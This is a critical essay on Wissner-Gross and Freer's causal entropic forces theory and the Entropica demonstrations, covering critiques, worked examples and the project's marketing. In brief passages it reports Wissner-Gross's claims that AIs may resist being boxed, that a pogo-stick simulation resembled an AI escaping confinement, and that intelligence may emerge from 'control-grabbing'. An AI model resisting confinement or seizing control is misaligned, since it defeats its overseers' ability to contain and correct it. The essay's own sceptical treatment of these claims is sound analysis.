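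Wissner-Gross told io9 in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* that, more generally, cooperation should emerge by itself if it yields more future possibilities than competition. The puzzle was designed to meet that condition, and the result doesn't show how agents that count only their own futures would behave.

### Grapes, marriage and tunnels

In an article that phymath999 reprints, Marcus and Davis object that the large disk uses its tool because Wissner-Gross arranged the simulation so that the disk would have the most options once it could touch the target. They call the examples handpicked cases that happen to suit the maxim of keeping options open.

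A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* went further, suggesting that one could run any simulation, see where the disks end up, and only then label them hand, tool and food. According to the letter, Wissner-Gross and Freer worked in the opposite order, starting with known animal experiments and building disk versions of them. But the letter doesn't list any puzzles that they tried without success. It also omits at least one earlier set-up, a balancing experiment with an agent on a pogo stick. Wissner-Gross told io9 that the software found a way of pushing up and down that could "break" the simulation, which he compared to an AI trying to escape its confinement. The experiment also illustrates Marcus and Davis's point that the behavior depends on how the simulation is set up.

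Marcus and Davis give counterexamples from ordinary life. Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, and when offered both, they take the grapes instead of waiting forever to keep the choice open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and this doesn't make them irrational. They argue that the theory can handle such cases only by "making different stories about what counts as an option" for each situation. They add that it offers no general way to apply the idea to real-world data or to match the system's goals to its programmer's.

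Wissner-Gross answers part of this in the TEDx talk that Amara transcribes, where he compares goal-seeking to a trip through a tunnel. He also gives the example of investors, who tie up money now to be richer later. A long enough time horizon can therefore justify a temporary loss of freedom.

A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose an agent in a room has two choices at every step. A tunnel takes three steps with no choices, and beyond it the agent has four choices at every step. With a horizon of four steps, the room offers 2⁴ = 16 paths and the tunnel only 4, so the agent stays. With a horizon of ten steps, the room offers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths and the tunnel 4⁷ = 16,384, so the agent goes in. The number of paths is equal at a horizon of six steps.

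An ape that never ate would starve and lose all its options, so a long horizon gives it a reason to eat rather than wait forever. The preference for grapes over cucumbers is harder to explain, because either food keeps the ape alive. The sugar in a grape may open more futures, but somebody would have to show this and do the same for every other preference. Counting physical paths literally, as the letter does for disks, would seem to make spilling a bag of rice more attractive than eating a grape, because the spill sets thousands of grains loose.

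Marriage can open futures as well as close them, but some people make a commitment knowing that it will leave them with fewer options for the rest of their lives. Under the theory, that can only be a mistake. The checkers programs described earlier had the same problem with winning. Wissner-Gross's answer works for goals that are useful because of what they lead to, but not for goals valued for their own sake. It also gives no reason to choose between two goals that open equally many futures.

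### The claim to be first

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that, to their knowledge, the puzzles mark the first completion of such standard animal cognition tests "using only a simple physical process". MIT physicist Max Tegmark said it was "impressive to see such sophisticated behavior spontaneously emerge" in *Model Suggests Link between Intelligence and Entropy*, Don Monroe's news story for the American Physical Society, which a blog reposted in 2021. Monroe describes him as not involved in the work, though Wissner-Gross and Freer thank him in their letter for helpful discussions.

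The equation is simple, but the process is more complicated because every small push requires a new round of simulated futures. The process is also physical only in that its rule has the form of a force. Ball (2013), writing for BBC Future before he saw the promotional video, noted that the disks had no real reason to obey such a force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) called the models descriptive rather than explanatory.

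In an exchange that Ball quotes, Davis suggested that physicists may like a compact equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, but that psychologists and AI researchers care little about compactness and look for explanatory or computational power.

"Completion" is the least convincing part of the claim. The disks make the movements that the animal tests require, which is interesting because their rule contains no reward for using a tool or pulling a string. But researchers use traps, delays and missing partners to distinguish understanding from simpler explanations, and the letter's main text reports no comparable tests. The video's narrator is more careful, describing the cooperation task as "a model version" of the animal task.

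Allen and Smith's work suggests what stronger evidence for tool use would look like. They built a game in which a player chooses a tool, places it in a scene and watches the physics run, and they compared people with a program that also simulates outcomes before acting. Unlike Entropica, the program had a stated goal in each puzzle. According to MIT News, it solved each puzzle about as often as people did and in similar ways, while a deep learning system that was good at Atari games could not generalize to puzzles it had not trained on. The 2013 letter contains one tool puzzle, with one tool, and no comparison with any animal's performance.

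## Stock trading and the other demonstrations shown only on video, and how Entropica was marketed

The Entropica video shows the pole and the two disk puzzles, then four demonstrations that are not in the 2013 paper: a game of Pong, a social network, a fleet of ships and a traded stock. These four take little more than a minute in total, according to the TEDx talk's transcript on Amara. The narrator also advertises uses for every demonstration in the video.

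| Demonstration | Where it appeared | Uses advertised in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a box | Paper | None |
| Balancing a pole | Paper and video | Humanoid robots, assistive technology |
| Tool use | Paper and video | Manufacturing, agriculture |
| Cooperation | Paper and video | Economic planning |
| Pong | Video | Gaming |
| Social network | Video | Health care, energy, intelligence (presumably the spying kind) |
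| Fleet of ships | Video | Autonomous defense, logistics, transportation |
| Stock trading | Video | Finance, insurance |

The narrator describes what happens on screen in each of the four video-only demonstrations in a sentence or two, without giving equations of motion, a time horizon, the number of runs or a comparison with any other program. The narrator also never identifies which object the force acts on, so the explanations below are guesses at how each demonstration could have worked.

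### Pong, friends and ships

The narrator says early on that Entropica can "play human games", but Pong is the only game in the film, and Entropica plays it against itself. One side must lose each point in such a match, so the score doesn't show how well Entropica plays.

The behavior probably depends on what happens after a missed ball. Suppose a paddle can move up or down at each step and the time horizon is ten steps. While the ball stays in play, the paddle has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves. If a miss at the fourth step ends the game, only 2⁴ = 16 remain, so returning the ball keeps more sequences available. If the game serves a new ball after a miss, all 1,024 remain and a miss doesn't reduce the paddle's options. Even when a miss ends the game, neither side gains by beating the other, because the opponent's miss ends the game too. Both do best by keeping the rally going, much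 like the checkers programs that never played to win. A paddle that simply followed the ball's height would also keep the rally going if it could move fast enough.

In the social network demonstration, "friends are constantly falling out of touch", and Entropica makes new connections to keep the network "well connected". In a simple model that could explain this, each friendship has an even chance of lapsing before the next step, so a network with 3 friendships has 2³ = 8 possible next states and one with 10 has 1,024. New friendships add possible futures because they may not last.

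But this count doesn't depend on where the friendships are. Ten people could form two separate groups of five in which everyone knows everyone else, for a total of 20 friendships. Twenty friendships could also connect all ten people in a single network. Both arrangements have 2²⁰ possible successors, so to prefer the second, the program would have to count something else, such as the people a message could reach. The narrator doesn't explain what the program counted or what "well connected" meant.

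The ships start in the Atlantic, and the narrator credits Entropica with "discovering and utilizing the Panama Canal" to reach the Pacific. The canal plays the same role as the tunnel in Wissner-Gross's talk. It had to be on the simulated map already, so the program discovered it only in the sense that some of the futures it sampled passed through the canal.

The number of random paths that cross the canal depends on the scale of the map. A ship at the entrance can easily cross a canal one step long by chance. But if the canal is ten steps long and the ship chooses at random between going on and turning back at each step, only one sequence of choices in 1,024 gets it across in ten steps. The designers therefore strongly influenced the result through the map and the time horizon. An ordinary route planner with the same map would also find the canal, and the narration includes no comparison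 with one.

### A stock that always comes back

The video's introduction includes the claim that Entropica could "even earn money trading stocks". The narrator later says that it traded "a simulated range traded stock", meaning one whose price moves back and forth between a floor and a ceiling. According to the video, Entropica found a strategy of buying low and selling high, and made its assets grow exponentially.

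io9 repeated the introduction's claim almost word for word in its April 2013 article, without mentioning that the stock was simulated. A reader of that article could reasonably have concluded that the software had made money on a real market.

Exponential growth is easy in a market like the one in the video. Suppose everyone knows that a price swings between 10 and 20, there are no fees, and a trader starts with 100 in cash. The trader buys 10 shares at 10 and sells them at 20 for 200. When the price returns to 10, the trader buys 20 shares with the 200 and later sells them for 400. The money doubles every cycle, reaching 100 × 2ⁿ after n cycles, or 102,400 after ten. This growth follows from the assumed range, so a program with only the instructions "buy at 10" and "sell at 20" would do equally well.

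Entropica supposedly had no such instructions, so its calculation has to make wealth attractive in some other way. It can do so if the program counts different holdings as different states. With 100 in cash and a price of 10, a trader who buys whole shares can own anything from 0 to 10 of them, which makes 11 possible portfolios. More cash allows more portfolios:

| Completed cycles | Cash when the price is 10 | Possible portfolios | Entropy if all are equally likely |
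|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| 1 | 200 | 21 | ln 21 = 3.04 |
| 2 | 400 | 41 | ln 41 = 3.71 |
| 3 | 800 | 81 | ln 81 = 4.39 |

Buying at the floor and selling at the ceiling makes more portfolios reachable later, so the force pushes toward those trades. However, the time horizon has to extend into the next price swing. Without fees, 10 shares and 100 in cash are interchangeable until the price moves, so with a shorter horizon the force doesn't push toward either.

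The result also depends on how the program counts futures. If it counted only sequences of buy and sell orders, a trader with $100 would have as many futures as a trader with $1 million, and there would be no push toward wealth. Wissner-Gross and Freer come closest to this subject in one sentence of their letter, where they suggest that causal entropy could provide a new physical definition of wealth, but they don't work out the definition there.

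The narrator calls the trading a "risk management ability", and the idea has some merit. In the table, each doubling of the money adds about 0.7 to the entropy. An agent that counts this way acts roughly like an investor who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, the strategy called the Kelly criterion. The agent would avoid ruin because a trader with no money has only one possible portfolio, an empty one.

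However, the Kelly criterion gives the size of a bet once the odds are known. Neither it nor causal path entropy supplies the odds. In the demonstration, the odds presumably came from the simulator, which had to contain some rule for how the price would move. A program that samples futures from a correct rule will find that a price of 10 leads back to 20, but it is searching known possibilities rather than forecasting the price.

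Nobody can supply such a rule for a real market. If a price of 10 is equally likely to go to 5 or 15, a trader who puts 100 into shares ends up with 50 or 150. The average logarithm of those amounts is the logarithm of about 87, so by this measure buying is worse than keeping the 100. A trader using the same method would then stay in cash, which is sensible but earns nothing.

A price can also leave its usual range and not return. If it falls from 10 to 5 and stays there, a trader who invested everything at 10 loses half of it. A simulator in which the price always recovers never produces this outcome, so nothing in the simulation favors keeping cash in reserve.

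With a fee of 1 percent on each purchase and sale, a swing from 10 to 20 still multiplies the money by 1.96, but a swing from 10 to 10.10 loses about 1 percent per cycle. Large orders also move prices. After 30 cycles without fees, the original 100 would have become about 107 billion, and nobody could spend that much on one stock at 10 without driving up its price.

The narration includes no mention of a starting sum, rate of return, fees, price rule or test on historical prices. The demonstration may show that a program that seeks more choices can trade profitably if it already has a good model of prices, but finding such a model is the hard part of trading.

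### From a patent application to "a grand unified theory"

Wissner-Gross and Freer presented the idea before Entropica had any publicity. In the abstract of a March 2012 conference talk, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, they wrote that a generalization of entropic forces could produce "archetypically intelligent behaviors" in a variety of mechanical systems. Later that year, Wissner-Gross filed the provisional patent application "Causal entropy engine" in his name alone. The US patent office doesn't examine provisional applications, and they lapse after a year unless the inventor files a full application.

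The letter appeared in April 2013 and promised public software. Press coverage began the same day. Wissner-Gross made much larger claims to reporters than he and Freer had made in print. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he said of the software, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is." He added that it needed no explicit goal, "unlike essentially any other" artificial intelligence, and described the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence".

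The statement about objectives has the same problem as the narrator's remark that Entropica "decided on its own" to balance the pole. The comparison with other AI leaves out the earlier work on empowerment.

Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies biological and social systems, told Inside Science that the paper was "provocative" and "not science as usual", and he considered it an honest attempt to deal with big questions. He did not claim to have checked the results, but thought it would be interesting to examine whether Wikipedia, considered as a system, behaves as the paper describes. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, was curious about how the software achieved "some impressive results" but had reservations, which he thought might come from differences in jargon between fields.

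Other coverage was less careful. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, credited the theory with "remarkable predictive power" and compared its behaviors to the work of enzymes and ribosomes in cells. The letter that presented the theory contains four simulations, and nobody had compared any of its predictions with measurements of a living thing.

Wissner-Gross was also looking for customers. Inside Science reported that a company he had founded was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defense, but did not name the company. Other press reports called it Entropica, the same name as the software.

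Marcus and Davis published their criticism in *The New Yorker* on 6 May 2013. Davis lists the article in *Writings for a general audience* as "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything", apparently a play on Wissner-Gross's phrase. Besides objecting to the physics and the choice of examples, they accused him of hype and asked for results that could compete with those of existing AI.

That demand would be harsh as a response to the letter alone, but it is fair as a response to the video. The video advertises applications in finance, logistics and defense, so it makes sense to compare Entropica with the programs that people in those fields already use. A reasonable test of the trading claim would be to run the software on past prices that its designers had not used, subtract fees, and compare the profit with that from buying the stock and keeping it. No such comparison is known for this or any other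 Entropica demonstration.

### The TEDx talk

Wissner-Gross gave his talk, "A new equation for intelligence", at TEDxBeaconStreet, an independent event, in November 2013. According to TED's page for the talk, TED's editors chose to feature it, which brought it a much larger audience. He showed the equation as F = T ∇S_τ and called it "probably the closest equivalent to an E = mc²" for intelligence that he had seen.

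The comparison with Einstein's formula is too generous to Wissner-Gross's equation. Einstein's formula relates two quantities that physicists can measure independently, so an experiment could prove it wrong. Entropica uses Wissner-Gross's equation to calculate a force, which the program then applies. Just before playing the video, he asked whether the equation predicts human-level intelligence, but the video includes no measurement of human or animal behavior that could have contradicted it.

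He also cited Go as independent support, saying that the best Go programs at the time used techniques that "try to maximize future options". Earlier that year he had put it more exactly to io9, saying that the best move is the one that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins".

These two rules can choose different moves. Suppose one move leaves 100 possible continuations, 90 of them wins, and another leaves 1,000, 300 of them wins. A program that follows the rule he gave io9 chooses the first move, with 90 percent wins, while a program that only counts options chooses the second, with 30 percent. The Go programs he described had winning as an explicit goal, so their success is evidence for sampling possible futures but doesn't show that a program can do without a goal.

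In the talk, Wissner-Gross suggested that an urge to take control of all possible futures may be more fundamental than intelligence, and that general intelligence might emerge "directly from this sort of control-grabbing". This would reverse the usual science fiction story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world.

No Entropica demonstration tested this. A test would need a system that starts with the urge but little ability, so that researchers could see whether the ability grows. Entropica has its abilities from the start because its designers supply the simulator and the sampling method. The word "control" also fits empowerment better than causal path entropy, because an agent can raise causal path entropy by setting off something it cannot control.

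Wissner-Gross had also said in the io9 interview that the theory predicts AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning that they would resist confinement. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself could conceivably become steadily better at maximizing its future possibilities. When io9 asked whether such an AI would be friendly, he replied that there was no universal answer yet. His only evidence on confinement was the pogo-stick simulation, which he called an early example of this only "in some mathematical sense". In the paper, the one object in a box moved to the middle and stayed there, though the box had no exit.

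### What became of Entropica

Three days after the letter appeared, Hewitt reported that the software was "available in demo form" from the authors' website. A search found no public release. Hewitt may have meant the film, since Wissner-Gross's publication list, on *Dr. Alexander D. Wissner-Gross*, includes a "demonstration video" and supplemental material with the 2013 paper but no program. The GitHub user dyth worked from the letter and its supplement, which also suggests that the original code was hard to get.

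No product was found either. Wissner-Gross's CV lists no company called Entropica, but it does list Gemedy, which he founded in 2011 and describes there as working on "intelligent government systems". Gemedy could be the company that Inside Science mentioned, because it already existed in 2013 and its field overlaps with defense, but neither source connects the two.

His CV lists nine publications after *Causal entropic forces*, none with the theory's name in its title. They include papers on reconstructing where electrocardiogram leads were placed, protecting images from tampering and teaming humans with robots. A short 2015 essay, "Engines of freedom", sounds closest to the theory.

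His patent list has no later entry titled "Causal entropy engine", so it seems that no full application followed under that name. The entry with the closest title is a 2015 provisional application for extracting and exploiting "causal networks". He and Freer received a securities trading patent in 2014, but its title, "System and method for relativistic statistical securities trading", matches a paper they published in 2010, well before Entropica.

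Wissner-Gross's biography on his website now describes him as founder and chief scientist of a company called Physical Superintelligence and a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, and does not mention Entropica. But in *How to Compress AI Timelines*, an issue of his newsletter *The Innermost Loop*, he recalls that he and Freer "once proposed" that intelligence is a physical force, and repeats the claim that simple systems driven by it "spontaneously use tools and cooperate".

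Wissner-Gross now pairs the force with Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction, which gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce past observations. "Solomonoff faces the past," he writes. "The force faces the future." The pairing addresses a gap in the 2013 paper, which left learned models of the world to others. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, so anyone building such a model would still need a workable approximation.
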